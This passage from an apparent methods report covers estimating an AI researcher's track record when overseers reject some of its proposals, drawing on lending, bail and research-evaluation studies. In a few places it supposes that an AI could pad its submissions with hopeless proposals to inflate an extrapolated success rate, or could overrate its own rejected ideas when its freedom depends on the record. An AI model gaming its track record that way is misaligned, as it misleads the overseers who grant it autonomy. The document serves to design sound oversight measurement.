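| Reweighting | 0.128 | 3.2 points |
| Doubly robust estimation | Not available | 11.7 points |
| Bayesian evaluation | 0.011 | 1.3 points |

An error of 0.123 is large, given that the models' actual ranking score was about 0.80. Kozodoi and colleagues describe the estimates from accepted loans as too optimistic. The estimates were even more optimistic in their simulated lending data, where accepted loans implied a default rate of 1.4% and the true rate was 21%. Reweighting barely helped on the real data, and doubly robust estimation did much worse than ignoring the rejected applicants. They attribute the latter result to the large number of features and the difficulty of adapting the method to lending.

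Bayesian evaluation, their own proposal, is a form of imputation. It takes each refused applicant's probability of default from an earlier scoring model, draws a random outcome with that probability, and calculates the performance measure as if the outcomes were real. It then repeats the draws and averages the results. For a success rate, this amounts to adding up the predicted probabilities. If the earlier model gave the rejected proposals in the worked example a 35% chance on average, the estimate would again be 38%. The method's success at Monedo therefore depended on having reasonable predictions for refused applicants.

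Monedo's loan approvals were fully automated, so most of the factors behind them were in the data. Kozodoi and colleagues therefore suspect that the outcomes were close to missing at random. In their simulations, Bayesian evaluation became less accurate when people overrode the scoring model based on information it lacked, but it was still more accurate than using accepted loans alone. Research overseers make every decision themselves, often for reasons that aren't recorded, so a laboratory should expect the method to work less well than it did for Monedo.

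Reject inference improved the scoring models themselves much less. A model trained only on accepted loans scored 0.798 at ranking applicants in the random sample. Reweighting raised this to 0.804 and one version of Heckman's correction raised it to 0.803, but another version lowered it to 0.744. Treating every refused applicant as a defaulter gave the worst result, 0.668, even though most of them probably would have defaulted. The researchers' own training method reached 0.817. It adds to the training data only those refused applicants who are neither too similar to accepted ones nor too different, and whose outcomes a simple model predicts with confidence.

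The paper also converts the gains into money, assuming that the average loan is $375 and that the lender loses half of what a defaulter owes. Better training was worth $2.97 per loan and better evaluation $29.27. The second figure seems inconsistent with the paper's statement that better evaluation adds at most 5.67 cents per dollar lent, or about $21 on such a loan. With either figure, better evaluation was worth several times more than better training. An AI's track record is also an evaluation, and ignoring rejected cases did more harm in evaluation than in training.

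Crook and Banasik had found a similar contrast two decades earlier, using data from a British lender that accepted almost everyone who applied for one product during part of 1997. The lender supplied the decisions it would normally have made, so they could train a model on the applicants who would have passed and test it on everyone. The model classified 76.2% of the normally accepted applicants correctly but only 70.8% of all applicants. Training on all applicants would have raised accuracy on the full group only to 72.2%. Reweighting raised that accuracy to 71.3% but made the model slightly worse at ranking.

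Banasik and Crook later suggested that there was so little to gain because the accepted loans already contained plenty of information about bad borrowers. The lender normally accepted two thirds of applicants, and nearly 30% of those turned out badly. They also report that a Heckman-type model had achieved only a small part of the modest improvement available. In simulations by Kozodoi and colleagues, their training method helped mainly when the lender accepted fewer than 20% of applicants.

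Accepted cases can also be a poor basis for choosing among models. Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues (2019), in *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*, trained a set of scoring models with different settings and ranked them twice, once on accepted loans and once on an unbiased sample. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.013, so a model's rank on accepted loans was almost useless for predicting its rank on the unbiased sample. A laboratory that compares AI systems by the success rates of their approved proposals could misrank them in the same way.

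### When the estimates shape the next decisions

A laboratory may also use its record to make new decisions, for example by training a model to screen proposals before an overseer reads them. The model's choices then determine which outcomes it is trained on next. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in AI systems where a predictor that uses little compute decides which actions to pass to a model that uses much more. If the predictor wrongly gives an action a low score, the action never runs and nothing corrects the score. Adding randomness to the choice helps only if the second model also runs some actions that score below the predictor's threshold.

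Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that a single round of retraining can go as wrong as the model allows, even if the applicants never change. In their example, 90% of a lender's applicants belong to one group and 10% to another, and all of them would repay. The model has one adjustable number, which can be zero or positive. Increasing it raises the smaller group's score and lowers the larger group's. If the lender had everyone's outcomes, retraining would set the number to zero and the lender would accept all applicants. But if the number starts even slightly above zero, the lender accepts only the smaller group, and retraining on their repayments pushes the number to its maximum. The lender keeps refusing the 90% of applicants in the larger group, who would all repay, and none of the outcomes in its data suggests a mistake.

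Collecting more outcomes from accepted applicants may not help. In a simulated loan market with 400 rounds of retraining, Valdrighi and colleagues found that a method that also used data from earlier rounds performed almost the same as one trained only on the latest accepted applicants. A doubly robust method became very inaccurate, perhaps because applicants below a strict threshold have no chance of acceptance. Their own method estimates a range of possible repayment rates for each refused applicant, and narrows it by assuming that similar applicants repay at similar rates. The ranges shrank to an average width of about 8 percentage points. However, the main simulation gave the method the true limit on how quickly repayment rates can change between similar applicants, which a lender with a strict threshold could not learn from accepted loans alone.

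Retraining can improve a model even when it is trained only on the outcomes of cases it accepted. In 500 rounds of simulated lending by Kozodoi and colleagues, a model retrained on the loans it had accepted improved as its data grew. But the default rate among the applicants it accepted remained about 6 percentage points higher, on average, than for a model trained on everyone's outcomes. Retraining is riskier if the laboratory also trains the model on imputed outcomes, because an early wrong guess about a rejected proposal then becomes training data for later guesses.

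Screening could remove whole research topics from the record. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a "sampling feedback loop", in which a group supplies fewer and fewer cases and may eventually disappear from the training data. If a few early proposals on a topic fail, a screening model may reject the next ones, and the topic's recorded success rate will stay at the rate set by those few results. An AI that learns from the same record may also stop proposing work on that topic.

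Selection can inflate a record even when every outcome is known. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studies language models that repeatedly propose changes and keep those that score well on a test set. It reports that after 19 rounds, these scores overstated the total improvement by 1.8 to 10.8 points on average, depending on the size of the test set. Some changes had scored well by luck, and the same scores were then used as evidence of improvement. A fresh test of the final version would expose this error, but it would not measure the proposals that nobody ran.

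### What the AI's record inherits

Imputation and reweighting both use the success rates of an AI's approved proposals to estimate how its rejected ones would have done. In the worked example, the 80 rejections count as 28 successes, although running them would have produced only 16. The AI gets credit for 12 extra successes because the overseers used information they didn't record to spot weak proposals.

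The AI's estimated score will be too low if overseers tend to reject proposals that are better than they look in the record. It will be too high if overseers reject mostly on merit and judge merit more accurately than it can be predicted from the recorded features.

A longer record makes the wrong estimate look more certain. With 200 proposals, the 95% confidence interval around the estimate of 38% runs from about 29% to 47%, which includes the true rate of 32%. This interval accounts only for chance in the approved proposals' results. With 2,000 proposals and the same rates, it runs from about 35% to 41% and excludes the true rate. A laboratory that gives an AI more freedom once its success rate reaches 35% would then appear to have solid evidence for doing so, although the AI's true rate is 3 points below that threshold.

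## Comparing strict and lenient reviewers

Imputation and reweighting overrate the AI in the worked example because overseers know things that aren't in the record. A laboratory can partly avoid this problem by assigning proposals at random to several reviewers. Each reviewer then receives equally good proposals on average, even in respects that nobody recorded. A lenient reviewer approves some proposals that a strict one would have rejected, and the results of those proposals show how that kind of proposal turns out.

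Suppose two reviewers split the 200 proposals, and a coin toss decides who gets each one.

| Reviewer | Proposals received | Approved | Successes | Failures | Success rate among approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 100 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| Lenient | 100 | 80 | 28 | 52 | 35% |

The lenient reviewer approved 40 more proposals than the strict one and got 8 more successes. If the lenient reviewer would also have approved everything the strict one did, the success rate was 20% among the marginal proposals, which only the lenient reviewer would approve.

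The AI's overall success rate is the rate a reviewer would see by approving every proposal. Going from 40 approvals to 80 added one success for every five extra proposals. At that rate, the last 20 would add 4 successes, for a total of 32 out of 100. This straight-line estimate matches the true rate in the example only because the proposals the lenient reviewer rejected happen to be as good as the marginal ones. If only 5% of the last 20 succeeded, they would add one success, and the true rate would be 29%, 3 points below the estimate. The estimate is likely to be too high whenever reviewers have some skill, because the proposals that even a lenient reviewer rejects should be the weakest.

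### Contraction

Lakkaraju and colleagues, who named the selective labels problem, used lenient decision-makers to test a rival decision rule against human judgement. Their method is called contraction because the rule shrinks the set of cases that the most lenient person approved. In a laboratory, the rival rule could be to run the proposals that the AI itself forecasts are most likely to succeed. Contraction would then work as follows:

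1. Find the reviewer with the highest approval rate and set aside everyone else's proposals. In the example, this leaves 100 proposals, of which 80 have results.
2. Rank those 80 by the AI's forecast.
3. Pick a stricter reviewer for comparison and note their approval rate, here 40%.
4. Reject proposals from the bottom of the ranking until the rule has the same approval rate. Here it rejects 40 more and keeps 40.
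5. Count the failures among those it keeps, and divide by all 100 proposals that the lenient reviewer received. Compare this with the stricter reviewer's failures, here 20 out of 100.

If 24 of the AI's 40 top-ranked proposals succeeded and the other 16 failed, selecting proposals by the AI's forecasts would have worked better than relying on the strict reviewer. The analyst can make this comparison without guessing any outcomes.

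But contraction can only remove approvals, so it cannot score the 20 proposals that the lenient reviewer rejected, even if the AI was more confident in them than in any others. It therefore tests the AI's ranking combined with the lenient reviewer's veto, and it cannot evaluate a rule that would approve more than 80% of proposals. It also needs yes-or-no outcomes and is unreliable if the most lenient reviewer handled few proposals.

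### Bail decisions in New York

Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) applied contraction to New York City bail decisions in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, using records on 758,027 defendants. They took the people released by the most lenient fifth of judges and had an algorithm select more of them for detention, starting with those at highest predicted risk. The algorithm could match the lower crime rates of stricter judges while detaining fewer additional people than those judges did. In the main analysis, "crime" meant failing to appear in court.

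The best-known figures in "Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" come from a separate exercise in which the algorithm decided every case. It could cut crime by up to 24.7% without detaining more people, or cut detention by up to 41.9% without more crime. Calculating these figures required imputing outcomes for the people whom judges had detained. Contraction supports the claim that the algorithm ranked defendants better than judges did, but the size of the gain depends partly on imputation.

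Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) also extrapolated to full approval in a prominent study of New York judges, *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*. They wanted to compare how often judges released white and Black defendants who posed the same risk, so they needed to know how many defendants of each race would miss court or be rearrested if judges released everyone. They imagined a "supremely lenient" judge who releases nearly everyone and so has almost no gaps in their records. No such judge existed, so they extrapolated from 268 real ones, who had handled 595,186 cases. Judges worked shifts on a rota, so whether a defendant met a strict or a lenient judge was largely a matter of chance.

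| How the misconduct rate is estimated | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Released defendants only | 27% | 33% |
| Straight line to full release | 33.8% | 40.0% |
| Quadratic curve | 31.9% | 39.4% |
| Local linear fit, which gives most weight to lenient judges | 34.6% | 43.6% |
| No assumptions about detained defendants | 20.4% to 43.7% | 23.1% to 53.6% |

The visible rate was roughly 5 to 10 percentage points too low according to all three extrapolations. Even with so many cases, the choice of curve alone changed the estimate for Black defendants by 4 points.

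Arnold and colleagues could not check these answers against the truth, but they tested the method on a quantity they could observe for every defendant. They predicted each defendant's risk from the case file, whether the defendant was released or detained. Then they used the predictions for released defendants to extrapolate the average for all defendants, and compared the result with the actual average prediction for all defendants. The 95% confidence interval from the local linear fit included the actual average for Black defendants and narrowly missed it for white defendants. A laboratory could run the same test with the AI's forecasts, because it has one for every proposal, approved or not.

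The analyst must also choose what to plot. The New York study fitted its line to the misconduct rate among released defendants, whereas the worked example used the number of successes per 100 proposals received. In the example, the success rate among approved proposals falls from 50% to 35% as approvals rise from 40 to 80. Continuing that line to 100 approvals gives 27.5%, which is impossible because the lenient reviewer's 80 approvals already include 28 successes. The two methods would differ much less if some reviewers approved nearly everything. The analyst should at least check that an extrapolated figure falls within the most lenient reviewer's worst-case range, which is 28% to 48% here.

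### What a laboratory would need

Laboratories tend to send a proposal to whoever knows the topic best, so a reviewer may seem strict only because their field produces weaker proposals. Assigning proposals by rota among qualified reviewers would solve this, as long as the analyst compares reviewers only within the same topic and period. Unlike a lottery over approvals, a rota never requires anyone to approve a proposal they would rather reject. Arnold and colleagues also checked whether lenient judges had received noticeably different defendants and found no clear sign of it. A laboratory could similarly check that its reviewers received proposals with similar forecasts and compute estimates.

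The comparison also requires reviewers to affect the result only through the decision to approve. This is fairly plausible for bail judges, who make one decision and then hand the case on. A research reviewer may suggest changes, find extra computing power or supervise the project, and any of these could raise the success rate. Having someone else look after approved projects would help.

The hardest condition to meet is that reviewers differ in strictness and not in taste. The 20% figure for marginal proposals assumes that the lenient reviewer would have approved everything the strict one did, an assumption economists call monotonicity. Suppose that 10 of every 100 proposals appeal only to the strict reviewer, and 6 of those would work. The table above would look the same. But the lenient reviewer's 28 successes would not include those 6, so the true success rate would be at least 34%, and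 the straight-line estimate of 32% would be too low.

Statistical tests often reject monotonicity, according to *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (2025), which discusses judges in particular. The resulting bias may be small, though. *Leniency Designs* (2025), a guide to these methods, describes research by Sigstad on courts where several judges rule on the same case. The judges often ranked cases differently, but not by enough to bias the estimates much. The guide also gives a weaker condition, average monotonicity. For research proposals, it requires the reviewers who would approve a given proposal to be more lenient, on average, than those who would reject it. With a dozen reviewers, this allows for some differences in taste, but with only two it is no weaker than monotonicity.

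A laboratory can imitate a panel by asking a second reviewer to vote on a sample of proposals without seeing the first decision. Only the first reviewer's decision would count, but the votes would show how often the strict reviewer approves a proposal that the lenient one rejects. People may vote less carefully, though, when nothing depends on their vote. A simpler check is to see whether the lenient reviewer approves more proposals of every type. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) made this check for recruiters and found that, in every demographic and educational group examined, applicants assigned to lenient recruiters were more likely to get an interview. That is reassuring, but recruiters could still disagree about individuals within each group.

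The New York extrapolation doesn't require judges to rank defendants in the same order. In a simple model that Arnold and colleagues describe, a straight line gives the right answer even if some judges are more skilled than others, provided lenient judges are as skilled on average as strict ones. In a laboratory with only two reviewers, differences in skill can't average out. If the lenient reviewer approves 80% of proposals because they struggle to tell good ones from bad, the 20% they reject could be much better than the line implies.

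Two reviewers are also too few to test whether the relationship is a straight line, since a straight line fits any two points. With only 100 proposals per reviewer, the estimates are imprecise too. In the example, the 95% confidence interval around the estimate of 32% runs from about 19% to 45%. Reducing the margin of error to 5 points would require about 1,400 proposals. The success rate of the marginal proposals is even less certain, with an interval from zero to nearly 50%.

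### Ranges that allow for differences in taste

A laboratory that doubts its reviewers rank proposals the same way can still calculate a range for the AI researcher's score. A single precise score would require the reviewers to use unrecorded information in the same way. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) points out that differences between decision-makers can narrow the range.

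D'Amour describes a version of this for two lending policies. For an overall success rate, it is the same as Manski's method with the three clinicians, which keeps only the rates that fit everyone's results. In the example, the lenient reviewer's results set both limits, 28% and 48%. If 30 of the strict reviewer's 40 approvals had succeeded, at least 30% of the AI's proposals would succeed. The lenient reviewer's 52 failures would still cap the rate at 48%, so the range would narrow slightly, to between 30% and 48%.

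The analyst can't just add the two reviewers' successes together, because nobody knows how many proposals both would have approved. *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* faces the same difficulty with the broader question of what the average outcome would be if decision-makers followed a different policy. It derives ranges for that average without assuming monotonicity.

Even when missing outcomes leave the AI's success rate uncertain, the data can support a firm conclusion about how to choose proposals. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, a draft from October 2026, compares decision rules by their accuracy for each of two groups and by how equally they treat those groups. When the data are enough to establish that an existing rule does not offer the best available trade-off, the draft shows how to build a single alternative that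 is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

### Showing reviewers the AI's advice at random

Reviewers may differ too little in strictness, or their differences may depend too much on taste, for the comparison to be of much use. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) creates a difference by randomising whether the human decision-maker sees an AI's recommendation. The human still makes every decision. A laboratory could similarly randomise whether a reviewer sees the AI's forecast for a proposal.

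Mistaken rejections remain hidden, with or without the forecast. But randomisation gives both groups the same share of good proposals on average, so if one group approves 8 more proposals that succeed, it must also reject 8 fewer that would have succeeded. The analyst can therefore calculate the difference in mistaken rejections without knowing how many either group made.

The same arithmetic works for the strict and lenient reviewers, because proposals were assigned to them at random. Per 100 proposals, the lenient reviewer approved 32 more failures and missed 8 fewer successes, for a net 24 more mistakes. The hidden outcomes confirm this difference, with 56 mistakes by the lenient reviewer and 32 by the strict one. The lenient reviewer does better only if missing a success is more than four times as bad as running a failure.

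Ben-Michael and colleagues tried this in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a risk-scoring system recommended either cash bail or release without a deposit. In their interim data, the judge saw the recommendation in 948 cases and did not see it in 943. Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with the system from about 70% to 75%, but didn't significantly improve the accuracy of decisions.

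They also estimated how the system would have done by itself, though it never decided a case. The estimate is a range because, when the system recommended release but the judge demanded cash, nobody knows how people would have behaved if released. But the range was narrow enough to show that the system would have made more mistakes than the judge in predicting missed court dates and new violent crime. It tended to recommend cash bail for people who would have caused no trouble. A large language model also did worse than the judge.

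A trial like this measures whether the AI's forecasts help people choose among its proposals, which is a different skill from having good ideas. It still gives only a range for the AI's own success rate. The team running an experiment shouldn't know whether the reviewer saw the forecast, in case that affects how hard they try. A reviewer who has seen 50 of the AI's forecasts may also start guessing the ones they aren't shown, which would make the difference between the groups harder to detect.

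### Proposals that no reviewer approves

All these methods estimate how rejected proposals would have done from similar ones that another reviewer approved, so they have little evidence when every reviewer rejects similar proposals. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest trusting the experts in such cases. They studied calls to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports to investigate. When a model put the chance of an investigation below 5%, they assumed the child would not have been removed from home. Similarly counting the lenient reviewer's 20 rejections as failures would give the AI a success rate of 28%, the lowest that reviewer's results allow. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that experts may agree because they share a misconception.

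A straight line instead gives firmly rejected proposals the same success rate as marginal ones, which rewards an AI for padding its submissions. Suppose the AI adds 100 hopeless proposals to its original 200, so that each of the two reviewers now has 150, and both reject all the hopeless ones they receive. The line assigns the padding a 20% success rate and puts the AI's overall rate at 28%, when the true figure is about 21%. The line also underrates an AI whose best ideas strike every reviewer as absurd, because it assigns those ideas the same 20%.

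A more lenient reviewer leaves less to extrapolate. In New York, using judges who released 90% of defendants instead of 80% halved the worst-case range. A research reviewer who approved 95% of proposals would leave a range of 5 points, but the laboratory would have to pay for many experiments that its other reviewers considered a waste of time.

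## Asking people or models to judge what would have happened

A person or a language model can read a rejected proposal and estimate the probability that it would have worked, even if every reviewer turned it down. This estimate replaces the missing result. In the worked example, an analyst can sum the probabilities for the 80 rejected proposals to get an expected number of successes, then add that to the 48 successes the overseers saw.

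The overseers are the obvious people to ask, but they have already rejected these proposals. Suppose they believe that 5% of the rejected proposals, or 4, would have worked. The AI's estimated overall success rate would then be 52 in 200, or 26%, when the true rate is 32%.

Here the overseers' estimate is 15 points too low for the rejected 40% of proposals, which makes the overall rate 6 points too low. For the overall rate to be within 2 points of the truth, a judge's average estimate for the rejected proposals has to be within 5. Mistakes about individual proposals matter less because they can cancel out. A judge with no idea which of the 80 would have worked could get the total right by answering 20% every time, while a judge who ranked all 80 correctly could get the total badly wrong. Many tests of judges only ask which of two proposals is better, so a good score doesn't show that a judge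 would get the total right.

### Judging a step that nobody took

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a test that relied on this kind of judgement. It used real sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic picked 129 moments where the researcher chose a direction that led the session off course before it recovered. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that point and suggested a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It preferred the suggestion of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time, and that of Claude Mythos Preview, the best in April 2026, 64% of the time.

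Anthropic says this isn't a like-for-like comparison, because it chose moments where the researcher's decision had room for improvement. In a footnote, it reports that the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time on a separate set of 127 moments where the researcher's move was already strong.

How often a model would win over a whole session depends on how common detours are. If every moment were of one kind or the other, the overall rate would be 64% of the detours plus 20% of the rest:

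| Share of moments that are detours | Overall win rate for the model |
|---|---|
| 10% | 24% |
| 25% | 31% |
| 50% | 42% |
| 68% | 50% |

This calculation assumes that the 20% Anthropic gives for the models as a group applies to Mythos Preview. The model would then win more often than the researcher only if more than two thirds of moments were detours.

A laboratory can make the same mistake with its own record if it reviews only the decisions that turned out badly. In the worked example, 60 of the 80 alternatives failed. If a proposal's chance of success didn't depend on whether its alternative succeeded, 12 of the 60 proposals rejected in those cases would have succeeded. Reviewers who looked only at those 60 cases would find 12 in which the AI was right and none in which the overseers were. But in the other 20 cases the alternative succeeded, and 16 of the rejected proposals would have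 failed. Over all 80 cases, the AI's proposal would have done better than the alternative 12 times and worse 16 times.

Even if the cases were chosen fairly, the judge would still be biased. Nobody ran the model's suggested step, so the judge had to imagine how it would have gone. It could see every bug and dead end on the researcher's route, but imagined experiments rarely include such problems. The judge also knew the eventual solution, which may have led it to favour any suggestion that resembled it. It came from the same family of models as the systems it was judging.

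Anthropic used the 127 strong moves to check for bias, and the result rules out a judge that nearly always prefers the AI, but not one that goes by how the researcher's route turned out. Such a judge would pick the model after a detour and the researcher after a strong move, whatever the model had suggested. If the judge went only by outcome, the model would win 100% of the time after detours and 0% after strong moves. The actual rates were 64% and 20%, which could still reflect a milder version of this bias. The bias is less likely to explain the rise from 51% to 64%, since both models faced the same moments. The test is therefore better evidence that the models improved than that they choose better than researchers.

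### Scores before and after the work is done

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, checked reviewers' opinions of research ideas by having people carry the ideas out. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea about language processing. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas and an AI agent the other 24. The recruits spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote up their results as short papers. They could change details such as the choice of dataset, but not the core method. Reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from then scored the finished projects, and Si and colleagues compared these scores with earlier ones for the ideas alone.

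| Reviewers' average score (1 to 10) | Idea only | Finished project | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI ideas, overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 |
| Human ideas, overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 |
| AI ideas, effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Human ideas, effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 |

The AI ideas initially scored higher than the human ones but ended up scoring lower. Their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas, but with only 43 ideas, the final difference between the two groups is not statistically significant. First and later scores were also only weakly correlated in most cases, so the early reviews were a poor guide to which projects would turn out well.

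The AI ideas came from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and the scores of ideas from current systems might fall less. The study also shows that a correction that works for one source of ideas can fail for another, a problem that doesn't depend on the model's age. If a laboratory had learned from the human ideas that reviewers score about 0.63 too high, it would have marked the AI ideas down from 5.38 to 4.75, still well above the 3.41 they received.

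Reviewers don't always favour AI ideas. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked eleven reviewers to assess 192 documents without telling them which half were AI proposals and which half were human papers from 2026. On a scale from 0 to 100, the reviewers rated the AI proposals' expected success at about 50 and the human papers' at 71. AI proposals that resembled no human paper scored lowest, at 47. Zhong and colleagues conclude that these proposals were weaker directions rather than overlooked opportunities.

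But nobody ran the AI proposals, and reviewers who distrust unfamiliar ideas would have given similar scores. The blinding also only partly worked, since reviewers correctly guessed that an AI had written the proposal in 86% of the reviews of AI proposals. An overseer's rejected proposals probably include many unfamiliar ideas, so outside reviewers could repeat the overseer's mistake.

### How far experts agree

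When there are no results, a natural check is to ask several experts and see whether they agree. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) did this in *TASTE* with ten AI safety researchers and 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The table shows how often the two pairs' preferences matched. Random choices would match half the time.

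| Preferences compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Before discussion, any level of confidence | 53% |
| After discussion, strong confidence only | 68% |
| The final 92 comparisons, which also needed a score gap of at least 2 points | 77% |
| The 50 of those where another researcher had scored both proposals | 83% |

The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices in 60% of the final comparisons. The 77% figure for people applies only to cases where one researcher was confident and saw a large difference in quality. The 40 borderline rejections in the worked example are more like the cases this filter removes, so agreement on them could be much closer to 53%.

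*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) points out that TASTE scores models against experts' preferences, not outcomes. A researcher may prefer a long shot at an important problem to a safe experiment on a minor one. Baig and colleagues analysed the discussions and attributed 21% of disagreements to differences in how people weighed importance, tractability and novelty, 23% to different expectations about matters of fact, such as whether a technique would generalise, and 17% to somebody misreading the proposal. A laboratory that wants to know whether a proposal would have worked should therefore ask for the probability that the proposal would pass its registered threshold, not for an overall score.

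More time might help too. The schedule allowed about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and a commenter on *TASTE* doubted that either people or models could form a considered opinion in that time.

If two judges make independent mistakes and each is right with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 68% would mean each is right 80% of the time. But experts read the same papers and follow the same trends, so they may well make the same mistakes, in which case this calculation would overstate their accuracy.

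Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, compared experts' judgements with real results. They gave 25 language-processing researchers 45 difficult pairs of ideas from published papers. For each pair, five researchers with relevant backgrounds predicted which idea had done better on a set of benchmarks. The majority was right 48.9% of the time, no better than a coin toss. Individuals sided with the majority in 75% of cases, not much more than the 69% expected if all five had tossed coins. In pairs where the more mathematically complex idea had done worse, the complexity often misled the experts, and a second opinion won't catch a mistake that experts share.

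### Models that approve too much

Language models are cheap enough to judge every rejected proposal, but they tend to approve too many. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reduced each of 1,099 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference to its hypothesis and experimental plan, leaving out the results, and asked 12 models whether the plan could properly test the hypothesis. The models passed 91.8% of the proposals that the conference's reviewers had considered sound, but also 74.0% of those that the reviewers had considered unsound.

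With a stricter prompt to assume that a proposal was unsound unless it was clearly strong, the models passed only 19.9% of the unsound proposals, but also only 36.2% of the sound ones. The effect varied widely between models. GPT-5.4, the best of the twelve with the standard prompt, rejected every proposal with the strict one, while Claude Opus 4.6 became more accurate.

The conference reviewers had seen the full papers, so their opinions of a method may have depended partly on the results. To check this, Ho and colleagues had 12 researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the plan alone. With the standard prompt, the models still passed 64.8% of the proposals that these researchers considered unsound. Both groups gave opinions about the method, and a sound experiment can easily miss its threshold.

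Suppose such a judge were exactly as good at recognising proposals that would succeed as these models were at recognising sound ones. In the worked example, 16 of the 80 rejected proposals (20%) would have succeeded. With the standard prompt, the judge would pass 0.2 × 91.8% + 0.8 × 74.0%, or 78% of the 80, and credit the AI with 62 extra successes instead of 16. With the strict prompt, it would pass 23%, or about 19 proposals. This is close to 16 only by luck, because if 48 of the 80 would have succeeded, the judge would still pass just 24.

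An analyst who knows how often the judge passes good and bad proposals can correct for this:

True share = (share passed − share of bad proposals passed) ÷ (share of good proposals passed − share of bad proposals passed)

For the strict prompt, this is (23.2 − 19.9) ÷ (36.2 − 19.9), which gives the correct 20%. But dividing by a difference as small as 0.163 makes any error in the share passed six times as large. With 80 proposals, chance can move the share passed by 9 points in either direction, which moves the corrected figure by more than 50 points. The correction is useful only when the judge's pass rates for good and bad proposals are very different.

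### Predicting the measured result

Other researchers have tested whether models can predict an experiment's result, which is closer to what a track record needs. Wen and colleagues (2025) found that off-the-shelf models did no better than guessing. A version of GPT-4.1 that was trained on 6,000 earlier pairs of ideas and could search for papers picked the better idea in 77% of 1,585 new pairs and in 64.4% of the experts' 45 pairs. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a much smaller model that scored 77.1% on pairs taken from public leaderboards, where GPT-5 scored 61.1%.

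These systems learned from ideas that people chose to run and publish, so they may do worse on the kinds of ideas overseers reject. Wen and colleagues also tested their system on unpublished projects from the study by Si and colleagues, where it compared each idea with a standard method. It was right in 21 of 33 cases (63.6%), but the sample was too small to rule out luck.

*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja et al., 2026) avoided the selection problem by running every idea. Three models proposed changes to existing solutions for eight machine-learning tasks. They were told to improve the score in half the cases and to worsen it in the other half. Five models then predicted the new scores. Usable results and predictions were available for 269 ideas. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, predicting the direction of the change correctly for 82% of them, and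 Kimi K3 did worst, at 69%.

Opus 5.5's predictions shared 49% of their variation with the actual changes. Bansal and colleagues report that all five models underestimated large changes. When an idea improved a score by 2 standard deviations, Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2 on average. Any sensible forecaster would show this pattern, because it hedges when uncertain. A laboratory, however, starts from the prediction for a rejected proposal and wants to know the result. The published figures imply that when Opus 5.5 predicted a gain of 1 standard deviation, the average gain was about 0.8, so its predictions were, if anything, slightly too extreme.

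If predictions average over possible outcomes, counting how many clear the threshold can give the wrong number of successes. Suppose each of 80 proposals has a one in five chance of a large gain and otherwise does nothing. Each proposal's average gain will usually fall below the threshold, so an analyst would count all 80 as failures when about 16 would have succeeded. Asking for the probability that each proposal would pass avoids this error.

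The study also found no sign that models favoured their own ideas, which suggests that a laboratory could let the AI judge its own rejected proposals. This result may not hold for an AI whose freedom depends on its track record, because the models in the study had nothing to gain from a high prediction.

Models predict better when they can see the results of related experiments. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 2,653 experiments from nine research projects and asked a model to rank new ones by their expected gain. Across five projects, giving the model records of earlier experiments from the same project raised the average correlation between predicted and actual rankings from 0.506 to 0.774. In one project, the weakest of 13 models did better with the records than the strongest did without them.

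Jaffe and Sherburn also let models see earlier results. They asked the models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments and compared their errors with those from guessing that the score would stay the same. The models have closed about half the gap between the error of that guess and the lowest error that random variation between runs would allow.

### Calibrating a judge on proposals that ran

A laboratory can measure a judge's errors on the proposals that it approved, and then correct the judge's estimates for the ones it rejected:

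1. Before the overseers decide, ask the judge how likely each proposal is to pass its registered threshold. This keeps the decision from influencing the judge.
2. Once the approved proposals have run, group them by the judge's forecast and calculate the success rate in each group.
3. Give each rejected proposal the success rate of the approved proposals with the same forecast.

Suppose the judge in the worked example gives every proposal a 60% or a 30% chance.

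| Judge's forecast | Approved | Successes among approved | Rejected | Corrected estimate of successes among rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60 | 33 (55%) | 20 | 11 |
| 30% | 60 | 15 (25%) | 60 | 15 |
| All | 120 | 48 (40%) | 80 | 26 |

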